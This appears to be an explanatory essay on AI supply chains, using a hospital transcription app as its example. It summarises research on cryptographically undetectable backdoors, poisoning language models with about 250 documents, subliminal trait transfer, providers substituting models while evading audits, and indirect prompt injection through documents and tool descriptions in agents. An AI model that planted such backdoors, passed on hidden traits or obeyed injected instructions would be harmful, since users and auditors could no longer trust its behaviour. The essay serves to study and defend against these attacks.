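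Versioning lets an operator pin all the parts of a system to a combination that works and return to it later. Suppose the transcription app looks up hospital guidelines while it writes a summary. An embedding model converts each passage of the guidelines into a list of numbers, and a search index stores the lists. To find relevant passages, the app converts its query in the same way and looks for similar lists. If the developer installs a new embedding model but keeps the old index, the app compares lists from two different models, which are not comparable. It still returns passages, but the wrong ones. No package file records that the index belongs with the old embedding model, so a resolver cannot detect the mismatch. The same problem affects an adapter and its base model, or a prompt and the output format it expects. When the model runs on a provider's machines, the customer may not be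 able to return to the old version.

Observability means that operators can detect a change in the system's behaviour and attribute it to a particular part. An incompatible software package often stops a program with an error message, but the app with the mismatched index keeps running, and a dashboard that tracks speed and error rates shows nothing wrong. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a similar system whose answers get worse over two weeks, during which its operators rebuild the index with a new embedding model, tighten a filter on the answers and edit the standing instructions. The operators may learn of the decline only from complaints, and any of the three changes could be the cause. Labelling each answer with the version of every part that produced it would narrow the search, but mainstream systems do not do this.

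### The illegal images in LAION-5B

Traceability means being able to list everything that went into an artifact and everything later made from it. A case from December 2023 shows what happens without it. The Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion captioned images. Developers had used the dataset to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, and other models. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the Observatory recommended that developers retire models trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them where feasible.

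Somebody first had to find out which models had been trained on LAION-5B, and no software kept track of them. A search could start with the companies that had publicly named the dataset as a source, but it would miss any that had kept their data secret. It would then have to cover every fine-tuned, merged, distilled or compressed model derived from the ones it found. A merged model combines several models and may have a new name, so if one record is missing, the search can miss every model later made from it.

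Examining the models could not fill these gaps, because there is no dependable way to tell from a model's weights whether its makers trained it on a particular image. The 1,008 instances were also about one in five million of the dataset's entries. The hospital that searched for Log4j had an easier problem, because a copy of Log4j is still recognisable inside a finished product. Even a full list of descendants would have left some doubt about each model, since its developer might have filtered out the images before training.

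Cesarano and Monperrus propose that organisations exchange signed statements about what their models were derived from, without revealing trade secrets. They argue that existing formats such as SLSA and in-toto cannot represent this ancestry because those formats assume that each step is deterministic and has a single parent. The single-parent claim seems too strong, since statements in both formats can list several inputs. The greater difficulty is getting competing companies to agree on what each must disclose.

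### Contributions that cannot be separated

If a software package is faulty, an engineer can usually take it out and put another in its place. Hopkins and colleagues call AI components non-modular because their contributions mix and nobody can easily separate them again. In the notation introduced earlier, each component has a function h that stands for what its maker did. A component v is non-modular if two different sets of functions,

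(hᵥ, hₐ, h_b, …) ≠ (h′ᵥ, h′ₐ, h′_b, …),

give v the same behaviour, where a, b and so on are its ancestors. Suppose someone merges two models by averaging their weights, and one weight in the result is 0.6. The original weights could have been 0.4 and 0.8, or 0.5 and 0.7. A person who has only the merged model cannot tell.

Ordinary code also satisfies this definition, because two different programs can behave identically. The more important difference is that a package usually remains a distinct piece of the finished program, whereas the first hospital's records do not correspond to any particular group of weights in the transcription model. If that hospital withdrew its records, the developer could be sure of removing their influence only by fine-tuning the language model again without them, and even that would fail if the language model's maker had also trained on them.

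Hopkins and colleagues also tested how far an upstream choice constrains a downstream developer. They used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. Their models had to identify the type of bird. The background stood in for a sensitive attribute such as race or sex, which should not affect a fair decision.

They trained base models to minimise

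prediction error + α × unfairness,

where a larger α puts more weight on fairness. They measured unfairness in three ways. Demographic parity requires a classifier to give the positive label equally often on both backgrounds. Equalized false positive rates require it to give that label wrongly equally often. Equalized odds require equal rates of both wrong and correct positive labels. The researchers then fine-tuned each base model with a fairness penalty that could differ from the upstream one in kind and strength. In all they trained over 10,000 models, with α between 0 and 25.6.

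Stronger upstream constraints worsened the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that the fine-tuned models could reach. The upstream definition of fairness affected these combinations more than the downstream definition did, and using the same definition at both stages brought no consistent benefit. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, a downstream developer can undo the upstream constraint, but doing so reduces accuracy or compromises her own fairness goal.

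The mathematics shows why. The fine-tuned model has the form

f(x) = r₁φ₁(x) + r₂φ₂(x) + … + r_Nφ_N(x),

where the φ's are the features that the base model extracts from a picture, and the r's are the importance the downstream developer gives to each. She can choose only the r's. If the base model's features no longer distinguish two kinds of picture, no choice of r's will bring the distinction back, just as the app could not recover the urgent visits after its supplier merged two labels.

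This limit arises partly because the researchers retrained only the final layer of each model. A developer who can retrain all the layers can change the features too. The experiment also used one dataset and a fairly small image model, so it does not show how much a modern language model would constrain the hospital app. Hopkins and colleagues do not regard this result as a reason to train base models without fairness constraints, since doing so also limits what developers can do later.

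### Backdoors that an auditor cannot find

The upstream developers in that experiment were not trying to hide anything. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines what a dishonest developer could conceal. In its example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. The key lets the firm reverse the decision on any application by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

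The model with the backdoor, h̃, outputs 1 to approve an application and −1 to refuse it. For any application x, the firm can use the key to find a very similar application x′ that gets the opposite decision, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient method can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained model. The bank's usual test of accuracy on past customers would not reveal the backdoor, because the altered applications almost never occur by chance.

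Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results. The broader one applies when an auditor can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In that case, the firm can plant a backdoor in any model, and the auditor cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure. It does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from an auditor who can read the weights.

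The other result holds even if the auditor has the weights and the training data. The firm runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. For random Fourier features, it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For the neural networks, it assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random graph. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but cryptographers widely accept them. The result shows that access to the weights and training data is not always enough to rule out a backdoor, though it does not show that anyone can hide one this well in a large language model.

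Some defences do not require the bank to find the backdoor. The firm could prove mathematically that it trained the model correctly, but this takes much more computing than the training itself, and the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. The bank could train the model further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive this. The bank could also add random noise to each application, but this works only if it knows roughly how large the firm's alterations are.

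*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a weaker attacker, who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Such an attacker has more difficulty hiding a backdoor. If the attacker uses labelled examples to teach the model a secret rule for recognising triggering inputs, a defender with the same number of her own labelled examples can run the same training and will usually get a model that recognises the triggers equally well. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

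The two papers do not conflict, because the dishonest firm controls more than the labels. Kaneko's defender also needs a good sample of triggering inputs, so she must already have reason to believe that a backdoor exists. The argument concerns how well the defender can reconstruct the backdoor's rule from that sample, so it does not help an auditor who is examining an unfamiliar model and has no triggers.

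### A few hundred documents among millions

Language models train on text from the public web, which strangers can edit. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of malicious documents across the model sizes tested. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the training text they included 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

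The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An earlier study assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

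Such a small share is hard to find by reading samples. If the average document in that training text were 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), there would be about 260 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a malicious one. An automated filter could scan every document and might easily catch gibberish, but documents that taught subtler behaviour could look ordinary.

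Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained models to answer harmful requests after a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious examples, even as the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000. This matters to a small developer, who may buy fine-tuning data from a contractor without seeing how it was produced.

The experiments have important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex behaviour might take more documents to plant. Further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor that switched the model's language. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the base model would survive the extra training that turns it into an assistant. The 13-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, so applying the constant number of documents to the largest models is an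 extrapolation.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing suspicious documents may not be enough if harmless-looking data can also influence a model. Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with, say, cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers. Then they fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists and ask for its favourite animal. The student sometimes names cats far more often than before, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

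Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from independently trained ones. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs makes a student with the same starting weights more like the teacher in general, which can include traits that have nothing to do with the task.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested whether a shared base model is necessary. It used two families of small research models, Pythia and OLMo, and compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table shows how many students preferred the animal more strongly than every control did, and how much those students' probability of naming it had risen.

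| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia, same starting weights but different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
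| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger when the student learns from numbers. When the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for teacher-student pairs that shared a base model. Most of the detailed experiments used a model with only 160 million parameters, and the traits were preferences for animals, trees and colours.

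Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their tests, it depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they retrained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues saw it with full retraining in their smaller model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in 12.9% when there was no system prompt. This makes the effect a less reliable way to pass on a trait, but it also means an auditor could test a model under the wrong prompt and miss a trait that customers will see.

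The effect can reach components that never trained on the teacher's data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an image generator that drew the favoured animal more often when it relied on an affected language model to interpret its instructions. The transfer mostly carried the concept of the animal, whether the teacher loved or hated it, which is some reason to doubt that subtler attitudes would transfer equally well.

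A developer who buys machine-written training data would want to know whether the model that wrote it was built from the same base model as her own. Often she can't find out, because the seller may not name the model or may not know what it was built from. Checking the data for offensive or biased passages would not answer the question, since the lists of numbers contained no such passages.

### Looking for an unknown trait

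Researchers have made some progress finding such traits inside models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes most of the effect to a single direction in the student's internal activity. Removing that direction suppressed the trait, and adding it to an untrained student produced the trait. Such methods help an investigator who already knows what to look for.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, try to detect an inherited trait without knowing in advance what it is. The suspect teacher model generates datasets for several different tasks, and an investigator fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model on each and records how the weights change. A skill such as programming should change the weights a lot for some tasks and little for others, while an inherited trait should change them by a similar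 small amount every time.

The method favours directions of change with a large average and a small variance. If Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how the changes vary and move together across the datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length one. An invented example with four datasets shows the effect:

| | Trait | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Change after each fine-tuning | 0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 | 2, 2, 10, 10 |
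| Average | 1 | 6 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 16 |
| Average divided by variance | 100 | 0.375 |

The skill looks six times as important as the trait if the investigator compares only the averages. Dividing the averages by the variance makes the trait stand out. The investigator can then amplify the trait's direction in the model and see which new topics appear in its output.

Egan and colleagues report that the method recovered animal preferences in a model with 7 billion parameters, and that removing them barely affected its other abilities. But the method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find, so a person has to interpret the result. It can also fail if a trait is useful for the tasks or varies a lot between them. The investigator also needs access to the teacher. The transcription app's developer has only the finished language model and may not know which teachers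 contributed to it.

### What weights, signatures and hardware can prove

Methods like this one require access to the weights. When a company publishes the weights, customers can also keep a copy, which protects them if the company later withdraws the model. But many companies that release weights keep the training data and logs private, so open weights improve versioning much more than traceability.

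Model signing, like software signing, lets a customer check that nobody has replaced a file since its publisher signed it. Publishers on Hugging Face rarely sign their models, according to research that Cesarano and Monperrus cite. In February 2024, researchers disclosed that about 100 models on the site contained malicious code that ran on any computer that loaded them. A signature from a known publisher would help customers avoid such files, and an ordinary security scanner can look for such code, but neither would reveal a backdoor in the weights of a model that its publisher had signed in good faith.

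Hardware-based attestation could provide evidence about the training itself. Some processors have a protected area that the machine's operator cannot alter, and they can sign a statement of which program ran there and on which data. A customer could then check that the maker followed the stated procedure without repeating it. This would expose an attacker who had changed the training program, but not 250 malicious documents in the dataset, because the statement would still correctly record which program and dataset were used. To guard against the dishonest firm in the loan example, the statement would also have to show where the random numbers came from. The customer must also trust the processor's maker. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the technology does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

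They also suggest repeating the training and checking whether the new model falls within the range of results that honest runs would produce. This might catch gross tampering, but a well-made backdoor would probably pass, because a backdoored model behaves normally on every input without the trigger.

They consider checking the deterministic steps separately the most practical proposal. Cleaning data, converting a file to another format and compressing a model can all give the same output every time. If the transcription app's developer receives a compressed version of a public model, she can compress the original herself and compare the hashes. An auditor with access to the raw text could likewise repeat the cleaning, so that only the training would have to be covered by hardware or by the maker's signed statement. This catches tampering between the steps. But malicious text already in the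 raw data would pass unchanged through an untampered cleaning program unless the program's rules happened to exclude it, and the auditor's hash would still match.

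## Hosted models that change without notice

A hosted model is one that its provider runs and the transcription app's developer reaches over the internet, so she has no copy of it. The provider can change the model between one patient's visit and the next, while the name in her requests stays the same. If she runs a compressed model on her own machines instead, she can keep the same file for years.

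### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a doctor finishes a visit and asks the app for a summary. The app builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the transcript and some passages from the hospital's guidelines. It sends the prompt to a routing service, which offers many models through one interface and decides where to forward each request. The model provider's software may add its own instructions and screen the text before the model receives it. The model writes a summary, another filter checks it, and the routing service returns the result to the app.

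| Layer | Who can change it | What the app's developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| The app's instructions, guideline search and final checks | The developer | Everything, if she keeps records |
| Routing service | The routing company | What she sent, what came back, and whatever the company discloses |
| Provider's instructions and input filter | The provider | Usually only their effects, such as a refusal |
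| The model and the software that runs it | The provider | A model name, sometimes with a date |
| Output filter | The provider | The text that gets through, or an error message |

The doctor sees only the summary. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest company in the second row could rewrite the prompt, override the developer's settings, insert hidden instructions, send the request to a cheaper model and edit the reply. A developer who runs her own gateway, such as LiteLLM, controls this layer herself.

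The fourth row also combines several parts. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a provider can send some customers' requests to another version of a model just by editing a routing rule. Running the same weights with different arithmetic software can also change the results slightly. A provider can therefore truthfully say that it has not changed the model, even though customers are getting different answers.

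### The component cascade

Neumann and Singh call the combined effect of these layers a component cascade. Each filter, prompt, data source or tool acts on what the previous one produced, so a small change early in the sequence can have a large effect by the end.

One example is a mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The system looks up the employee's recent messages, which mention deadlines and late nights at work. An outside service then classifies the situation as a mental-health crisis. The company's server passes a crisis plan and the background to an openly available language model, which writes a reply suited to a crisis. The employee was expressing momentary stress, but the system has filed a formal report.

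A test of the language model alone would probably find nothing wrong, because the model received a crisis plan and followed it. The outside service might also do well in a test on single messages without an employee's work history. A test of the whole chatbot could reveal the false alarm, but only if the testers tried a mild complaint from someone with a record of late nights. Even then, they would not know which component had caused the false alarm.

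Something similar could happen in the transcription app. Suppose the developer instructs the model to list every drug with its dose, and the provider later adds an output filter that removes opioid doses to prevent misuse. Summaries for patients on morphine would then omit the dose. The instruction and the filter each work as intended, and the provider's tests of the model would still pass because the model still writes the dose. Rewording the instruction may not help, since the filter is applied after the model writes the summary.

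Neumann and Singh use their chatbot as an illustration. They do not measure how often such effects occur in real products or estimate how many faults whole-system tests would find, but their argument is a good reason to run such tests.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known evidence that a hosted model's behaviour can change is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They first asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

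Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that all 500 numbers in the primality test were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "yes" or zero by always answering "no". They tested both versions of GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version almost always called a number prime, and the June version almost always called it composite. In most cases, neither version checked for divisors.

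Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from long, expensive initial training, which the provider does not repeat. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, happens regularly, and affects which capabilities the model displays for a given prompt. They argue that GPT-4 had switched from one guess to another, which is not evidence of lost ability.

The figures that people now usually quote, a fall from 84% to 51% in three months, come from a revision of the study that added 500 composite numbers. The objection that the test contained only primes therefore doesn't apply to them. With equal numbers of primes and composites, the overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each. If GPT-4 did as well on the primes as in the first version of the study, its accuracy on the composites must have been

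March: 2 × 84.0 − 97.6 = 70.4%

June: 2 × 51.1 − 2.4 = 99.8%.

Narayanan and Kapoor found that the June result is almost exactly what a model would get by always answering "no". But the March version did better on composites than their account suggests. The discrepancy probably arises because they left out numbers with a factor below 30, and about 19 in 20 composites in the range they used have such a factor. The March version may have recognised the easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest.

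The revised figures show a real drop in performance on this task, but they do not show a loss of ability. The June version mostly skipped the reasoning the prompt asked for. In the first version of the study, its replies averaged 3.8 characters, compared with 821 in March.

### How changed behaviour breaks a product

An update to a model can break an app even when the model keeps the ability the app needs. Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to solve 50 programming problems and return only the code. In March, 52% of its answers ran and passed the tests unedited. In June only 10% did, mainly because the model had started putting formatting marks around the code. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June answers passed. GPT-4 had become better at these problems, but a product that ran its June answers directly would have failed on 90% of them.

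A change as small as a capital letter can break software that relies on a hosted model. When the researchers told GPT-4 to answer "yes" or "no" in square brackets, it complied 99.5% of the time in March but 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalised the first letter of the answer. A program that searches for "[yes]" does not recognise "[Yes]", though a person would hardly notice the difference.

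Average scores can also understate changes. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% in the March version to 82.4% in the June version, but 12.2% of its answers were different. The June version corrected some mistakes and made new ones. A hospital that had learned where the March version was unreliable would have had to do the same for the June version.

The developer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker and thought people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. He was more concerned about the lack of release notes. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, he said developers were building on "a platform that changes in completely undocumented and mysterious ways every few months".

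### Fixed versions and their retirement

Customers could still select the older version for a limited time, although Cesarano and Monperrus cite the fall from 84% to 51% as a case in which they had no way to do so. Chen and colleagues could compare the two versions because OpenAI offered both through its API as snapshots, fixed versions that a customer can request by date. But according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept each snapshot available for only a few months at the time and required developers to move to a newer one, so customers could only postpone the change.

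Developers can still request a specific snapshot of a model by using a dated name, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". If they use an undated name, such as "gpt-5", the provider decides which snapshot they get. Providers may also promise notice before they retire a model. In 2025, for example, Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Developers can use that time to test a replacement and rewrite their prompts, but they still lose the version they had tested.

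A snapshot also fixes only the model. The provider can still change its filters or instructions, and a routing company can change where it sends requests. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that a customer can enforce a fixed version only with a local copy, or with a copy in a neutral registry that the provider cannot alter. Customers of a hosted model normally have neither, so they depend on the provider's promise and their own tests.

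### A small test for change

Suppose the developer sends the same 200 prompts, made from invented patient visits, through the app every month. The system refuses to summarise 10 of them one month and 24 the next. A hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt, so she wants to know whether the increase could be chance.

The refusal rate has risen from 0.05 to 0.12. Over both months it is 34 out of 400, or 0.085. The usual test for a difference between two proportions gives

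z = (0.12 − 0.05) / √(0.085 × 0.915 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.07 / 0.0279 ≈ 2.5.

If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 1.2% of the time, so the developer has fairly good evidence of a change. The formula treats the two months as separate samples, although she used the same prompts in both. A paired test, which counts only the prompts whose result changed, supports the same conclusion, with a z between 2.4 and 3.7 depending on how many of the original 10 the system still refuses. But if she ran the test every day and investigated every result this unusual, she could expect four or five false alarms a year.

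The test does not tell her which layer caused the extra refusals. Suppose the model refuses a share m of the prompts, and an output filter blocks a share f of the replies that remain. The total refusal rate is

r = m + (1 − m)f.

In the first month, m might have been 0.05 and f zero. The rate rises to 0.12 if the model changes and m becomes 0.12, or if the model stays the same and a new filter blocks 7.4% of its replies (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.074 ≈ 0.12). She counts 24 refusals in both cases. The routing company could also have switched providers, or a colleague could have edited the app's instructions.

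She can narrow this down by changing one layer at a time. If she restores last month's instructions and the refusals fall to about 10, the new instructions were probably the cause. If they stay at 24, she can send the same prompts straight to the provider. If the refusals then fall to about 10, the routing service is probably the cause. If the provider's own service also refuses 24, the change is on the provider's side, and she may be unable to narrow it down further. The wording of the refusals can help, since a filter may return a standard message that the model would not write, but the provider decides whether to show that difference.

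### Comparing the model with a reference

A customer may suspect that the company is serving a different model altogether. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the answers. The customer sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two collections of answers. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, she counts the positions at which both have the same character. Her measure of the difference is

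D = (average matches within the reference answers) + (average matches within the service's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two collections).

Suppose answers from the same collection match at 30 positions on average. If answers from different collections also match at 30, then D = 30 + 30 − 60 = 0, and the two sources look alike. If they match at only 24, then D = 30 + 30 − 48 = 12. To test whether chance could explain a D of 12, she pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new collections and recalculates D. If only 10 of 1,000 such shuffles give a D of 12 or more, chance alone would produce a D that large about 1% of the time.

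In simulations with 10 answers per prompt, the test detected a median of 77.4% of changes such as compression, watermarking and fine-tuning. Gao and her co-authors then used it to audit 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, some by as much as a different model's would.

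These results do not show that 11 services were cheating, because a provider may compress a model for speed or make a mistake in its settings. However, only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that would affect the answers. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited companies, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says the company did not know about the research before publication.

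The audit was possible because anyone can run Llama from its published weights. For a closed model, a customer can test a reseller by comparing its answers with those from the provider's own service. She can also compare the provider's current answers with ones she saved earlier. This may show that something has changed, but it can't show that the earlier model was the advertised one.

### When the provider tries to pass

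*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) examined how well such tests work against a provider that tries to avoid detection. Asking the model for its name was the least reliable method, because a hidden instruction could make it give another model's name. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style were right only about half the time when distinguishing compressed models from the originals, no better than guessing.

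The comparison test was also easy to weaken. When the simulated provider used the substitute for only 20% of requests, the test flagged it barely more often than it would flag an honest provider. On smaller models, the test rarely detected compression even without such mixing, a much worse result than Gao and her co-authors had reported. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. A customer's own unpublished prompts are harder to recognise, but sending the same ones repeatedly could still reveal that she is testing.

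Cai and colleagues found a stronger signal in log probabilities, which record how likely the model considered each token it produced. To use them, an auditor needs a copy of the model and a provider willing to supply them. The values can also vary with the hardware and software. The most reliable check would be hardware-based attestation of the model that is running. In a small trial with 64 simultaneous requests, attestation reduced the text produced per second by less than 3%, but it works only if providers adopt it.

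A newer test by Miao and colleagues is much cheaper. It repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models tend to pick some options more than others, so the pattern of choices serves as a fingerprint. With five questions and 250 requests, the test detected most substitutions among 16 models, including recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 0.3 to 4.8 US cents per audit. However, it sometimes also flagged a model when only its settings had changed. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that from outside the service, the test cannot distinguish a substitute model from added tools, document searches or other changes in the software around the model.

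### What unofficial resellers serve

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied resellers that offer well-known models without the provider's permission, often in countries where the provider does not sell them. They found 187 research papers that used 17 such services. They tested three of the services in depth, using fingerprinting to check eight models on each. Of the 24 combinations, 11 (45.83%) did not match the advertised model, and another three matched it poorly.

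The method had wrongly flagged about 3% of honest services in a controlled trial, so error alone should produce fewer than one false alarm among 24. But not all 11 mismatches involved a cheap model replacing an expensive one. One service's GPT-5 mini looked like the larger GPT-5, and two services' Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. The sample excluded routers that disclose their suppliers, such as OpenRouter, so the mismatch rate does not describe routers in general.

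A standard benchmark might not have exposed even a clear downgrade. The model that one service offered as GPT-4o mini had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.9% on a set of difficult science questions, close to the official GPT-4o mini's 44.6%. The gap was much larger on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o mini scored 14.4%.

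The largest drop in accuracy was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the fingerprints matched and all three services appeared to serve the model they advertised. Its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through these services, compared with 83.8% through Google's own. The three also agreed with Google's answers at nearly the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%. They might have shared an upstream supplier or a faulty setting, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause from the answers.

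## AI agents that pick their tools and suppliers while running

An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. Some of those tools may belong to companies the developer has never dealt with, whereas a developer who uses a model through a reseller has at least chosen the reseller.

Suppose the transcription app's developer turns her app into an agent. It still writes the summary after each visit, but it also arranges whatever the doctor asked for, such as a blood test, a referral or a letter to the patient.

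### How an agent finds and calls a tool

A language model only produces text, so it needs another program, the host, to act on what it writes. The host gives the model a list of tools along with the doctor's request. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. To book a blood test, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name, the patient's number and a date. The host runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then requests another tool or gives its final answer.

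In the simplest arrangement, called function calling, the developer decides exactly which tools the host offers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets a host use tools that other organisations run. The host requests a list of tools from a tool server, which returns each tool's name, description and inputs. The developer could connect her agent to a laboratory's server and a pharmacy's server without writing code for either.

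An agent can also use skills, downloadable folders of written instructions and optional code. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to October 2025, when they appeared in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Within three months, community registries listed more than 98,000 skills. A skill's main file, SKILL.md, contains the model's instructions for when to use the skill and how to run its code.

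| | Tool the developer wrote | Tool on another company's MCP server | Downloaded skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | The developer's systems | Usually the other company's machines | The user's machine, usually with the user's full permissions |
| What the model reads about it | The developer's description | The server's description | The skill author's instruction file |
| Who can change it | The developer | The other company, at any time | The author, for anyone who downloads a new copy |
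| What the developer can inspect | Everything | The description and the results | All the files |

A developer cannot keep an old version of a tool server or a hosted model. She can keep an old copy of a skill, but the skill's code can reach far more of the user's computer than a tool server can.

### Why nobody can list the components in advance

A package manager works out which packages a program needs before the program runs. An agent's components depend on what happens during the run. Let s₀ be the text the model starts with, including the doctor's request and the tool descriptions. At step k the model picks a tool tₖ on the basis of the text so far, and the host adds the tool's result rₖ to that text:

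tₖ = π(sₖ₋₁)

sₖ = sₖ₋₁ + rₖ

Here π stands for the model's way of choosing, and the plus sign means that the host appends the result. The run uses tools t₁, t₂ and so on, but nobody can know t₂ before seeing r₁. For example, if the laboratory's server has a free appointment, the agent books it; if not, the agent may look for another laboratory and use its server. The same request can also lead to a different run, because hosts usually let the model choose its words partly at random.

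An agent that calls one of 20 tools at each of five steps could follow 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different sequences. The order can matter because each result influences the next choice, as in the component cascades described earlier. The developer can list the 20 tools, but she can't list every component the agent might use if one of those tools searches the web, installs packages or downloads skills, because the agent can then bring in components that did not exist when she released it.

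The model picked the second laboratory's server for one patient, and the next patient's run may not use it. The server isn't a direct dependency, because the developer never chose it, or a transitive one in the usual sense, because no other component required it.

### Third-party text that acts as an instruction

Most programs treat the text they process as data. A word processor displays the sentence "delete this file" without deleting anything. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the contents of documents as one sequence of text. Model providers train their models to give some parts more authority than others, but this is a learned tendency, and a model can still follow instructions in text it should treat as data.

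Suppose a specialist's letter says, "Please forward the full record to our new office." The agent has to judge whether the doctor wants this done or the letter merely mentions it. Security researchers call the deliberate use of such text indirect prompt injection. Even without an attacker, the agent may send referrals to an address that nobody reads any more if a clinic's outdated web page tells doctors to use it.

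A document that can change what the agent does is in effect a dependency, and anyone who can edit it is an upstream supplier. The same applies to tool descriptions. Because the model processes all the descriptions together, one company's description can also affect how the agent uses other companies' tools. If the pharmacy edits its description to recommend a medication check before any appointment, the agent may start contacting the pharmacy before it books blood tests, even though the laboratory has changed nothing. The developer may not know that the pharmacy edited its description.

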